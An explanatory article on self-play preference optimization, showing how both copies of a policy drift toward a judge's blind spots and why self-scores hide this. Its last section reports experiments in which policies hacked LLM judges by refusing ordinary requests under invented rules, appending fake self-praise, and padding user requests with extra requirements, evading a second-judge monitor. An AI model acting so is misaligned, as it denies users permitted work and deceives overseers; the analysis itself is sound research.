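# Self-play preference optimization and the drift of both players toward the judge's errors

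## What is self-play preference optimization, and what does its judge know?

Self-play preference optimization is a family of methods for training a language model against itself. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, a judge compares them two at a time, and training makes the winning responses more likely. The judge is also a model, which takes a prompt and two responses and returns the probability that the first response is better. Researchers proposed these methods in 2023 and 2024 as an alternative to the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a technique used to turn raw language models into chat assistants such as ChatGPT.

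No judge is right about every response. When the judge wrongly favours some kind of response, training rewards both the model and its opponent for producing more of that kind, because the opponent is a copy of the model. Both copies may then drift toward the judge's errors, or the competition between them may limit the drift, since each copy gains from whatever the other does badly. The outcome depends on what the copies compete for and how developers made the judge.

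### Where a judge comes from

In ordinary RLHF, developers show people pairs of responses, record their choices, and fit a reward model that scores each response on its own. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that people choose one response over another depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores put all responses in a single ranking, but a population's preferences may not fit one. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a group that prefers a to c, c to d, and d to a. Such a cycle can arise even when every member of the group has a consistent ranking, and no set of scores can reproduce it. A pairwise judge can, because it compares two responses directly instead of scoring each one alone. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues,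 2024) also suggests that direct comparison could avoid reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its designers intended.

The most direct way to get a judge is to train a model on pairs of responses until it assigns high probability to the one that people picked. PairRM, a judge that recurs in this literature, was trained this way. It has 0.4 billion parameters, far fewer than the 7 billion in the model that Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained with it in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*. Developers can also prompt an existing language model with the question and both responses and have it choose the better response, as Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024) did with GPT-4 in *Direct Nash Optimization*. Munos and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by starting from a prompted model and then refining it on human choices.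 A third option is to prompt the policy itself to judge. "Policy" is the usual word for the model under training, considered as a probability distribution over responses.

Munos and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, a fitted judge returns exactly the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one response to the other, whichever policy wrote the responses. With finite data, the judge's accuracy on a given pair depends on how much data its developers collected on similar pairs. Munos and colleagues expected this to affect pairwise judges less than reward models, but it still matters a good deal in self-play because training changes the responses that the judge has to compare. Coverage, meaning how well the judge's training data represent the responses a policy now produces, can be good in the first round and poor by the last.

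### The preference game

J(y, y') is the probability the judge gives to response y being better than response y'. The notation omits the prompt. For two policies π and π', J(π, π') is π's expected win rate against π', which is the average of J(y, y') over all prompts when y is sampled from π and y' from π'. J(y, π) is the expected win rate of a single response y against responses sampled from π.

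The theory assumes that the judge is antisymmetric:

J(y, y') = 1 − J(y', y)

If y beats y' with probability 0.7, then y' beats y with probability 0.3. A response compared with itself wins with probability 0.5, and so does any policy playing against itself. A prompted language model can violate this assumption if the order of the responses sways it, but averaging its verdicts over both orders fixes this.

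In the preference game each player supplies a policy and receives the probability that the judge prefers its response. One player's gain is the other's loss. The problem is to find

max over π, min over π', of J(π, π')

that is, the policy whose worst win rate, against the most awkward opponent available, is as high as possible. The minimax theorem of game theory guarantees a solution, and because of antisymmetry both players can use the same one. This is the equilibrium of the judge's game: a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time according to the judge. The argument is short, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, give it in a line. The equilibrium policy scores one half against itself and is also the best reply to itself, so no rival can get more than one half against it. In the cycle of a, c and d the equilibrium gives each option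 with probability one third. Where a single score does explain all the verdicts, it gives only the responses with the highest score.

Game-solving algorithms normally train two players against each other, which is unstable and, for large models, expensive in memory. Swamy and colleagues prove that one is enough. If two copies begin with identical policies, antisymmetry gives them identical losses, so the same update rule leaves them identical after the first round, and after every later round by induction. The second player can go. In most of the methods below, then, "both copies" are one network that developers sample twice, and the opponent moves because the network does. (A fixed opponent, by contrast, stays the same throughout training; it is usually the policy from which training began.)

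### One round of training

In Wu and colleagues' procedure, the current policy writes five responses to each prompt. PairRM compares them with one another, and a response's average score estimates its win rate against the current policy. The procedure keeps the responses with the highest and lowest averages. It then adjusts the network so that, for each kept response, the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one is close to η × (win rate − 1/2). A response's probability therefore rises if it wins more than half its comparisons and stays the same if it wins exactly half. Wu and colleagues ran three such rounds, with about 20,000 prompts in each.

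The step approximates an exact rule, which in theory applies to every possible response:

next(y) ∝ current(y) × exp(η × J(y, current))

Here ∝ means "proportional to" (the new probabilities are rescaled to add up to one), and η is the learning rate. Swamy and colleagues derive the same rule from their more general algorithm.

Suppose the model can give only two responses, A and B, each with probability 0.5, and the judge prefers B with probability 0.7. B wins 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.6 of its comparisons against the current policy, and A wins 0.4. With η = 1, the update multiplies the odds of B against A by exp(0.2), about 1.22, which raises B's probability from 0.50 to 0.55. The gap between the two win rates stays at 0.2 however probability is split between A and B, so the odds grow by the same factor each round. B's probability reaches 0.88 after ten rounds and approaches 1, the equilibrium,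 as the rounds continue.

With more responses, and cycles in the preferences among them, the latest policy may circle the equilibrium without settling. The theorem in Wu and colleagues concerns the average of the policies from all T rounds. That average's distance from equilibrium shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. In practice, developers generally keep a single network, either the last or the one that does best on validation data, and they stop after about three rounds. The theorem is a reason to think the update moves the policy toward equilibrium in the judge's game, but it is not much of a guide to the policy that three rounds produce.

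### The reference policy and its penalty

Most versions penalize each player for diverging from the policy it started from. This reference policy, which I will write as ref in formulas, is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning.

Only Munos et al. and Zhang et al. include that penalty in the game itself. Wu et al. and Rosset et al. start from the reference policy but keep each new policy close to the previous one, so the distance from the reference policy can add up over the rounds.

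With the penalty, the first player's payoff becomes

J(π, π') − τ × KL(π, ref) + τ × KL(π', ref)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average over π's responses of log(π(y)/ref(y)). It is zero when the two policies agree and large when π concentrates on responses that the reference policy rarely gives. The number τ sets the price. The update now pulls toward the reference policy as well:

next(y) ∝ current(y)^(1−ητ) × ref(y)^(ητ) × exp(η × J(y, current))

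This rule stops changing the policy when each response's probability is proportional to ref(y) × exp(J(y, π)/τ). In the example with A and B, if the reference policy gives them equal probability and τ = 0.1, B ends with a probability of 0.88, about what it would reach after ten rounds without the penalty. The guarantee of winning half the time now holds only if the penalties count toward the score.

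Munos and colleagues justify the penalty partly on the grounds that the judge is often more accurate on responses like those of the reference policy, so it is prudent to stay near them. But the penalty depends only on distance from the reference policy. It is as large for a move toward better responses as for an equally long move toward worse ones, and it does little to discourage an error that the reference policy already makes often. In practice, the penalty can have little effect. When Zhang and colleagues removed it, responses on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 general instructions, grew 3 to 4 percent longer.

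The main methods differ mostly in how they carry out the update:

- Nash-MD, from Munos and colleagues, plays the policy against a mixture of itself and the reference policy, and its latest policy provably converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game.
- SPO, from Swamy and colleagues, supplies the proof that one player suffices, with experiments on simulated control tasks and none on language models.
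- DNO, from Rosset and colleagues, turns each round into a regression on win rates, and in practice puts GPT-4's own responses among the candidates.
- SPPO, from Wu and colleagues, is the procedure with five responses and PairRM.
- INPO, from Zhang and colleagues, learns from pairs of winners and losers without estimating any win rates, and includes the penalty.

### The judge and the true preference

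All of these guarantees are relative to J. Rosset and colleagues prove, for instance, that each exact update produces a policy that beats its predecessor more than half the time, by a margin that grows with the size of the step. The proof holds for any preference function developers choose. If the function is wrong about B in the example above, B's probability still rises to 0.88 in ten rounds.

A separate symbol, P*(y, y'), denotes the true preference that the judge is meant to represent. Nobody can query it directly, so experimenters use a known correct answer or a stronger evaluator in its place, and this substitute may have faults of its own. For example, the version of GPT-4 that AlpacaEval 2.0 uses as its evaluator tends to favour long responses, so the benchmark also reports a win rate that corrects for length.

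A blind spot is a set of responses on which the judge's verdicts are systematically wrong against the true preference. A common example is length. If two responses have the same correct content but one is padded with repetition, a judge with this blind spot consistently chooses the padded one, even though a reader would choose the shorter. Wu and colleagues think they saw a policy exploit this when they compared SPPO with IPO, another training loss, over three rounds with PairRM as the judge. In the last round, PairRM preferred the IPO model, which wrote longer responses, while the GPT-4 evaluator favoured SPPO. They attribute the disagreement to a length bias in PairRM, which is plausible but inferred from the pattern of results.

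The definition includes the word "systematically" because random errors don't change which option wins on average. Suppose a judge is right on average but flips each verdict at random with probability ε, below one half. A win rate of J then becomes 1/2 + (1 − 2ε)(J − 1/2). Every advantage shrinks by the same factor, so the equilibrium without a penalty stays the same. Such noise can still slow or spoil learning from a limited number of comparisons. When Swamy and colleagues flipped verdicts in their control tasks, SPO kept up with a learned reward model in some environments and did noticeably worse in others. A blind spot does change which option wins, and collecting more comparisons from the same judge doesn't correct the error.

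### Three kinds of judge

Self-play experiments use judges with quite different relationships to the policy, so results from one setup may not hold in another.

With a fixed outside judge, such as PairRM or GPT-4 in the work above, J is the same function in every round. The game and its set of equilibria therefore stay the same, and so do the judge's blind spots, even as the policy changes. The theorems were developed for this case, and the question about drift is also clearest here.

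A frozen copy of the policy can also serve as judge. Developers save the model before training and prompt the saved copy to compare the trained model's responses. J is again constant, so the same mathematics applies, but this judge is likely to err in different places. The copy and the policy learned from the same data, so the copy may well miss the mistakes that the policy tends to make.

In the remaining set-up, the judge changes with the policy. Self-Rewarding Language Models (Yuan et al., 2024) prompts the model to judge its own responses, trains it on those verdicts, and repeats the process with the new model. Each round has its own J and equilibrium, so a convergence proof that assumes a single J does not cover the whole sequence. A blind spot may shrink as the model improves, or grow as the model learns from its own mistaken verdicts.

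## How can two players with opposed interests move toward the same error?

Self-play has a good record in chess and Go, where opponents punish weak moves and the rules settle who has won. When two language models compete for a judge's vote, the judge's verdict takes the place of the rules, but it can be wrong. If the judge favours padding, padding is strong play, and the opponent has no incentive to counter it by writing better answers.

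### Why opposed payoffs do not pull the players apart

Suppose each player faces an opponent who plays the current policy π. If the first player answers with response y, it receives J(y, π). If the second player answers with y, it receives 1 − J(π, y), which equals J(y, π) by antisymmetry. A given response therefore earns the same payoff against π for either player, so the same response is best for both.

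Players with opposed payoffs don't always have the same best move. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Against heads, the first should show heads and the second tails, because they have different roles. In the preference game, both players have the same role, and they conflict only over which of them wins.

Each player can only submit responses, so neither can gain by showing that the judge is wrong. If one player starts using a response that fools the judge, the other will lose with a better response but draw by copying it.

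*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) calls a game transitive when the difference between two players' ratings explains their results. Self-play suits such games because it supplies a sequence of ever stronger opponents. It improves players according to whatever rating the game implies, and here that rating comes from the judge and includes its errors. Co-adaptive drift is the movement of both players toward a blind spot of the judge because each is rewarded for winning there.

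### A worked example

Suppose a model can answer a prompt in three ways. A is a good response, B is mediocre, and E exploits a blind spot in the judge, perhaps by padding a thin answer with invented references. The judge prefers A to B with probability 0.8, which matches the true preference. It also prefers E to A and E to B with probability 0.9 each, although the true preference is for A and B over E, each with probability 0.9. The starting policy gives A a probability of 0.50, B 0.499 and E 0.001. Training uses the exact update rule with η = 1 and no penalty.

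In the first round, A wins 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.499 × 0.8 + 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.649 of its comparisons against the current policy. B wins 0.350 and E wins 0.900. Multiplying each share by the exponential of its win rate gives 0.957, 0.708 and 0.0025, and dividing by their sum gives new shares of 0.574, 0.425 and 0.0015. Repeating the calculation produces the table below. The last two columns compare each policy with the starting policy, first by the judge's preference and then by the true preference.

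| Round | A | B | E | Judged win rate over start | True win rate over start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.499 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.574 | 0.425 | 0.001 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.812 | 0.181 | 0.007 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 9 | 0.905 | 0.062 | 0.033 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 12 | 0.873 | 0.025 | 0.102 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| 15 | 0.717 | 0.010 | 0.273 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 18 | 0.442 | 0.003 | 0.555 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
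| 25 | 0.046 | 0.000 | 0.953 | 0.89 | 0.13 |
| 30 | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.993 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

For nine rounds, training works as intended. Nearly all the comparisons that matter are between A and B, the judge decides those correctly, and the true win rate climbs to 0.61. By then, E's share has grown from one response in a thousand to one in thirty.

A also loses its main source of wins. It succeeded early by beating B, but as B disappears, A mostly meets other copies of A, against which it can only draw. E still beats A nine times in ten. The gap between the judged win rates of E and A widens from 0.25 in the first round to about 0.40, and E overtakes A at round 18. By round 15, the true win rate is already slightly below one half, so the model is worse than it was when training started. The judged win rate rises throughout, and the copies' score against each other stays at one half.

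Halving η roughly doubles the number of rounds before each event, so the order of events is a better guide to real training than the counts.

The end point doesn't depend on the example's numbers. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) study a family of iterative training rules that includes this one. They call preferences strongly transitive if the responses can be ranked so that, for any three of them, the highest beats the lowest at least as often as it beats the middle one, and at least as often as the middle one beats the lowest. The example's judge meets this condition with the order E, A, B. For such preferences, they prove that all the probability ends up on the top response, provided that every response starts with some probability and there is a strict advantage somewhere at each step down the order.

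Chen and colleagues also ran their rules for 3,000 iterations on 4,924 strongly transitive preference tables, each covering four responses. They built the tables from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored model responses on several attributes. Policies became nearly deterministic as the updates grew more aggressive or relied more on the current policy. The runs involved no language model, so they check the mathematics but provide little evidence about how a network would behave. Chen and colleagues treat the collapse as a loss of diversity in which only the best response remains, but their proof also holds if the judge ranks the wrong response first.

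### What the drift needs

In the example, the policy must sometimes sample E, the judge must prefer E even to good responses, and training must not correct the judge. If any of these conditions fails, training can end with A instead of E.

The update rule multiplies a response's current probability, so a response that starts at zero stays there. If E starts at zero, only A and B are available, A takes over, and the true win rate over the starting policy approaches 0.65. Language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the outcome depends on whether E appears among the responses that the judge compares. Wu and colleagues' procedure samples about 100,000 responses a round, which would include about a hundred copies of E if its probability were one in a thousand, but probably none if it were one in ten million.

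A low starting share gives limited protection against E, because that share grows exponentially. Under the exact rule, cutting it from one in a thousand to one in a million only delays the crossover from round 18 to round 35. A network can also make E more likely without ever sampling it, if E resembles responses that have been winning. For example, a model rewarded for long answers may begin to write answers longer than any the judge has compared.

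The responses a judge gets wrong are often ones its training data barely cover, and the starting policy may seldom write them either. An opponent can still make them attractive. *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) shows this with another set of three responses. People have compared the first two, and the first always wins, but nobody has compared the third with either. To be cautious, the designers score each policy using the judge that rates it lowest among those that fit the data.

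A player who always gives the first response could then score zero, because the opponent can give the third and the data are consistent with a judge that always prefers it. Splitting evenly between the first and third guarantees a score of a quarter, and no strategy guarantees more. The cautious player therefore gives half its probability to a response that nobody has evaluated. Ordinary self-play uses a single fitted judge instead of the worst one consistent with the data, so it would move to the third response only if that judge favoured it.

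Suppose the judge still wrongly prefers E to B but correctly prefers A to E, with probability 0.9. E's win rate against the starting policy is now just under one half, and it falls as A replaces B, so E never rises above its initial share. As the model improves, an error that only ranks bad responses above mediocre ones therefore stops mattering, while an error that ranks them above good ones matters more.

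The size of the error mostly affects how fast the players move toward it. If the judge prefers E to A with a probability of only 0.55, E still takes over, but this takes about 120 rounds. Developers who stop after three rounds might never notice such an error, even though it completely determines the equilibrium.

The drift continues only if nobody corrects the judge. Suppose that after round 9 the developers ask people to compare some current responses, find that people dislike E, and retrain the judge until it judges E correctly. E then declines about as fast as it grew, and after nine more rounds it falls below its original rate of one in a thousand. Munos and colleagues describe such a process, in which developers keep the pairwise judge between iterations and add comparisons of the new policy's responses. They expect this to be easier than with a reward model, which would need relearning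 each time.

Correction works best once some drift has happened, because a sample then contains more examples of E. A sample of 300 pairs would contain about one at round 1 and about twenty at round 9. The new labels must come from a source other than the judge, since relabeling with the judge would only reproduce the error. Gupta and colleagues instead adjust the judge against the current policy during training, within limits set by the original data.

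### Why this is not collusion

When two copies of a model settle on an answer that fools their supervisor, they can seem to be colluding. Colluding parties normally coordinate to gain something at another's expense, and each gives up a gain it could make by breaking the agreement. For example, a member of a price cartel could sell more by undercutting the others.

The copies cannot gain jointly by colluding in the preference game, because their payoffs always add up to one. Each gets half whether both write A or both write E. They need no agreement to keep writing E, since a copy that switched to A would win only one comparison in ten. Staying with A would take coordination, because if both copies agreed to write only A, either could win nine comparisons in ten by switching to E.

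Swamy and colleagues' proof that one player is enough also supports this point. In the proof, the two copies stay identical throughout training without needing to communicate or recognise each other as copies. This also holds for update rules that involve randomness.

In the example, the two players don't need to start out identical. E's judged win rate against any opponent is at least 0.1 higher than A's and 0.4 higher than B's, so a model would move to E whichever opponent it trained against.

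Safeguards against collusion, such as stopping the copies from exchanging signals or pairing models from different families, don't change which response the judge prefers. A model from a different family might write E less often at the start, which would delay the drift toward it.

### When the judge's preferences go in circles

The players drift toward a single response when the judge prefers it to all the others. Suppose instead that E fools the judge only when compared with A. The judge prefers E to A, A to B, and B to E, each with probability 0.9, so no response beats both of the others. E gains when A is common, B gains when E is common, and A gains again when B is common.

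The equilibrium gives each response a one-third share, so the error never goes away, but the latest policy does not settle there. Chen and colleagues prove that, in a symmetrical cycle like this one, a policy that starts anywhere near the equilibrium moves away from it under the rule without a penalty and keeps oscillating. For these numbers and η = 1, their equations imply that a small swing takes about 28 rounds to complete and grows by 2 to 3 percent a round. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) addresses the same instability with a method whose latest policy converges to the equilibrium, so in this example E's share would settle at one third.

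Cycles of this sort appear in trained agents. In *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020), almost all the saved versions of an agent trained by plain self-play on a form of rock-paper-scissors alternated between beating and losing to earlier and later versions. That cycle comes from the game itself, with no faulty judge involved. Chen and colleagues found oscillation in many of the 118 cyclic tables they built from HelpSteer, though its strength varied a lot between tables. Those cycles are somewhat artificial because Chen and colleagues picked an attribute at random for each pair, so different comparisons could depend on different qualities.

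*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that apparent cycles in a language model's preferences can come from mixing several orderings, each coherent by itself. A judge that sometimes rewards brevity and sometimes thoroughness could produce a cycle without being wrong in any single comparison, so a cycle doesn't prove that the judge has a blind spot.

How often real judges cycle varies by model. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models compare responses from sets of three other models. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent on 4 to 8 percent of instructions, depending on the set, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's on 21 to 23 percent. Newer judges are not reliably more consistent. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports transitivity violation rates of 4.7 percent for GPT-4o,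 12.2 percent for Llama-4 and 15.3 percent for Gemini-2.5.

GPT-4-Turbo was least consistent when the three models were of similar quality. That is worrying for self-play, where all the responses come from one model and many will be about equally good.

A judge's preferences can form cycles on individual prompts but not on average. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all the instructions, with each pair shown in both orders, they found no cycles among 20 models. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) describes a way to split pairwise verdicts into a part that fits a single ranking and parts that form cycles. The ranking part makes the policy drift toward one response, and the cyclic parts keep it moving.

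One network answers every prompt, so a habit that wins on most of them, such as padding, would probably behave like E in the table, with cycles only on particular prompts. This is an inference from comparisons between finished models, which differ from each other much more than successive versions of one policy do. A short run would not be enough to test this, because three rounds cover only a small part of a 28-round cycle, and E's share could rise during them whether or not it fell later.

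## Why do the players' own scores not show the drift?

Nobody labels real responses A, B or E, so developers running self-play cannot see E's share grow. They have to rely on scores, and the most obvious one, the policy's win rate against its own copy, is always one half.

To see why, draw two responses, y and y', from the same policy π. The pair is as likely to come up in one order as in the other, and by antisymmetry the judge's probabilities for the two orders add up to one. The average over all pairs is therefore

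J(π, π) = 1/2

for every policy, however good or bad. At round 18 of the earlier example, nearly half of all comparisons set E against A, and E wins nine in ten of those. But each win for one copy is a loss for the other. The score is the same at round 9, when the policy has been improving, and at round 30, when E has taken over.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. In one experiment, a response's reward was its win rate against the policy's other responses to the same prompt. This made the average reward constant, so they tracked progress by comparing the policy with a fixed model, GPT-4o.

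The spread of the individual win rates does change. In the example, their standard deviation falls from 0.15 at the start to 0.10 at round 9, as B disappears, then rises to 0.20 at round 18, as E displaces A. A rare but excellent response would produce the same rise as it became more common, so the spread can show that some response is displacing the usual ones, but not whether that response is good.

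### What a scalar reward shows

In ordinary RLHF, the reward model's scale stays the same throughout training, so developers can at least see the average score change between, say, step 100 and step 1,000. Gao, Schulman and Hilton tracked such scores in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a "gold" model in place of human preferences, trained other reward models on its verdicts, and optimized policies against those proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

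The proxy curve alone could not have revealed the fall in the gold score, since it would also have risen if the policy had kept improving. It did show that the policy was still changing, and occasional gold scores were enough to find where the two curves separated. In self-play the corresponding curve is flat from the first step, so it doesn't even show whether the policy is changing quickly or has stopped.

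### Other instruments

Developers can get a score that changes during training again by comparing the policy with something fixed. The table below does this for the earlier example and includes a second judge with a weaker form of the same blind spot. This judge prefers E to A and to B with probability 0.6 instead of 0.9, and judges A against B correctly.

| Round | Score against own copy | Judged win rate over start | KL distance from start | Second judge's win rate over start | True win rate over start |
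|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| 12 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| 18 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 3.4 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 6.8 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The judged win rate over the starting policy shows that training is having an effect, and for nine rounds it stays close to the true win rate. After that, it keeps rising even as the policy gets worse. It also becomes less sensitive near 100%, because a policy that already wins nearly every comparison has little room to show further change.

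Distance from the reference policy rises sharply once E takes over, but only because E was rare to begin with. A policy that always gives the same response has a distance of 6.9, the logarithm of 1,000, if that response started with a probability of one in a thousand, but only 0.7 if it started at one half. Like the penalty, the distance does not depend on whether the response is good or bad. A sudden jump in distance is therefore a good reason to read some responses, but a small distance is only weak evidence that the policy has not drifted toward the judge's errors.

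Developers can easily track length and format by counting words, headings, bullet points or refusals in every round. If E is padding, average length will rise with E's share. But better answers are sometimes longer too, and counting only catches habits that someone thought to count. Length was a useful clue in Wu and colleagues' comparison of SPPO with IPO because they already suspected that PairRM favoured long responses.

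The second judge's win rate rises to 0.64 and then slips to 0.60. Developers could easily mistake this for a run that had levelled off, though by round 30 people would prefer the starting policy nine times in ten. A second judge without the blind spot would reproduce the last column, so developers would see the downturn after round 9.

### Matches against earlier versions

Another option is to save old versions of the policy and play the new one against them. Researchers in evolutionary computation studied this idea long before language models, because they faced a similar problem. They coevolved populations of programs whose only measure of success was how well they did against each other. *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2004) points out that each generation meets different opponents, so its scores are not comparable with those of earlier generations. From these scores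 alone, you cannot tell progress from cycling or random drift. The field calls this the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay where she is.

Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, built simple "number games" to study how a player's perceived performance differs from its performance on an external metric. Some games had cycles of superiority, which can return a population to strategies it has already tried, even though each step looks like an improvement.

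Cliff and Miller proposed an early remedy, matches against ancestors, in *Tracking the Red Queen* (1995), while coevolving simulated pursuers and evaders. After a run, the best individual of each generation plays the best opponent from every earlier generation, and a grid of shaded squares shows the results. Steady progress should produce a smooth gradient, because the newest players beat the oldest by the widest margins, whereas regular cycling should produce diagonal bands, because a player beats its recent opponents but loses to some from further back.

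Real plots were harder to interpret. Of the 22 that Cartlidge and Bullock found in the literature, eight showed progress, four showed none, and ten had an irregular tartan pattern; none had regular bands. Their own experiments with rock-paper-scissors showed that both irregular cycling and random drift can produce tartan, so they recommend checking such plots against measures specific to the problem.

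Players that reliably beat their own ancestors can also still lose to other opponents. In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon describe a predator-prey experiment by Nolfi and Floreano that compared two training regimes. In the first, individuals faced only the current champion of the other population. In the second, they also faced its past champions. The second regime produced individuals that beat their own ancestors more reliably, but in some circumstances they lost to individuals from the first. Miconi and Channon therefore suggest matches between individuals from separate runs, which have not adapted to each other.

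In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair (1998) measured a network's progress against an opponent that played no part in its training. They began with a neural network whose weights were all zero and repeatedly played it against a slightly altered copy, moving the weights a little toward the copy's whenever the copy won. The outside opponent was PUBEVAL, a moderately good backgammon program that had learned from expert preferences. The network's win rate against PUBEVAL rose from zero to about 33 percent in 20,000 generations and then began to falter.

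Over the same period, altered copies beat the current champion more and more often. This surprised Pollack and Blair, who had expected a stronger player to be harder to beat. They concluded that a few games were not enough to tell two similar players apart, so lucky challengers could make the champion worse. After they required challengers to win by more, the network was winning 40 percent of its games against PUBEVAL by generation 100,000.

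Opponents of equal strength helped networks learn, even though they hid progress. When Pollack and Blair trained networks against a fixed opponent instead, the networks soon had little left to learn from a weak one and learned very little from a strong one at first. Self-play worked better than either because it kept the chance of winning near one half, where a game is most informative. But Pollack and Blair also warned of "mediocre stable states", in which two learners settle into a narrow style of play that exposes neither one's weaknesses. They thought the dice helped prevent this in backgammon by forcing players into unfamiliar positions.

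All these remedies rely on correct match results, which the rules of backgammon guarantee but a judge does not. The judge's errors also affect matches against old versions. In the example, the judge prefers every later policy to every earlier one, because E's share only rises and A only gains on B. Cliff and Miller's grid would therefore show perfect progress.

Against the starting policy, the round-9 policy has a judged win rate of 0.64 and a true win rate of 0.61. Against the round-9 policy, the round-18 policy has a judged win rate of 0.72 but a true win rate of 0.30. The judged win rate is therefore higher for the second nine rounds, which are mostly drift, than for the first nine, which are nearly all improvement. A judged win over the previous version also adds little information, because Rosset and colleagues' theorem guarantees it after an exact update, whether or not the judge is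 right. Comparisons with older versions are more useful for detecting cycles. When the judge's preferences are circular, a policy will eventually lose to one of its earlier versions, and those losses would appear in the grid.

An outside opponent doesn't solve this if the same judge still decides the matches. A judge that prefers E to every good answer will prefer it to another company's good answers too. To get the benefit that Pollack and Blair got from PUBEVAL, developers have to replace the judge as well as the opponent.

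### Would a second judge notice?

Liu and colleagues tested this with trained language models, though not in self-play. Each run trained a single policy, and in the main experiments the judge scored responses one at a time from 0 to 9, with no opponent. A stronger judge also graded the policies throughout training, so the results show when a second judge detects that a policy has learned to exploit the first.

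Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as the stronger judge and treated its verdicts as the gold standard. They used it to label about 164,000 training examples and fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models on the labels to serve as training judges. The non-reasoning judges gave a score immediately, while the reasoning judges first wrote out an analysis, having learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning as well as its scores. The researchers then trained policies from three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps and had gpt-oss-120b grade the policies' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

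With non-reasoning judges, the second judge's scores did show the drift. Most policies eventually earned the highest possible score from the judge that trained them, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then dropped severely. This happened at every judge size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, although with larger judges the drop generally came later and from a higher peak. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy did not prevent the drop.

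With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, both sets of scores rose. The scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then quickly to very high values. Training appeared to have worked by both sets of scores.

Liu and colleagues found the problem by reading the responses. A policy trained from Llama-3.1-8B had learned to refuse ordinary requests, invent a rule that forbade them, and add an assessment praising the refusal, formatted as if the response had already ended. For example, it declined a request for an essay on habits that lead to success. It used this strategy consistently in the 100 examples they inspected. They rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions several times to target the strategy, but the model still failed to detect it.

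A third judge, GPT-4.1, did little better. On the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, it compared each of the same policy's responses with one from a baseline model. The policy scored 89.6 percent on the creative writing part, ahead of Gemini 2.5, but only 39.1 percent on the hard prompts. Policies trained from the other two starting models did not reach the same level.

GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so this is a weak test of an independent judge. A judge from a different company may not be independent either. Later sections describe accepted errors that carried over between model families and a Gemini evaluator that shared the training judge's preferences.

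The experiment closest to the preference game used a fixed pairwise judge. It trained only one policy, but it rewarded each response by its win rate against other responses from the current policy, much as in self-play. Pairwise judging took about six times as long, so Liu and colleagues ran the experiment on a smaller scale, with an 8-billion-parameter judge. The non-reasoning version of this judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b's labels on 90.0 percent of test pairs, and the reasoning version on 94.8 percent.

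The results followed the same pattern. When gpt-oss-120b compared the policies with GPT-4o, it detected severe reward hacking in the one trained with the non-reasoning judge and rated the other highly. The highly rated policy had again learned to manipulate judges. One tactic was to restate the user's request with extra requirements that its own response met, which could make a competing response look incomplete. GPT-4.1 tended to treat the added requirements as the user's own. The policy scored 90.8 percent on creative writing and 86.2 percent on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3, even with the benchmark's control for style.

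A judge's accuracy before training did little to predict these outcomes. Liu and colleagues measured judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a scale where 100 is perfect. A non-reasoning judge with grading guidelines written by gpt-oss-120b scored 89.7, and the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 89.3. Yet gpt-oss-120b's scores fell sharply for policies trained with the first judge and rose sharply for those trained with the second. An agreement score measures how well a judge grades ordinary responses, but training steers the policy toward responses that the judge grades wrongly.

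The collapse returned when Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without having them imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. They conclude that judges need access to this reasoning to be effective. Imitating it may also have given the judges gpt-oss-120b's blind spots. A policy that learned to fool these judges would then also fool gpt-oss-120b, whereas gpt-oss-120b would catch a policy that exploited some other judge's errors. The experiments do not separate these explanations, but a second judge is a poor safeguard if the first one learned from it.

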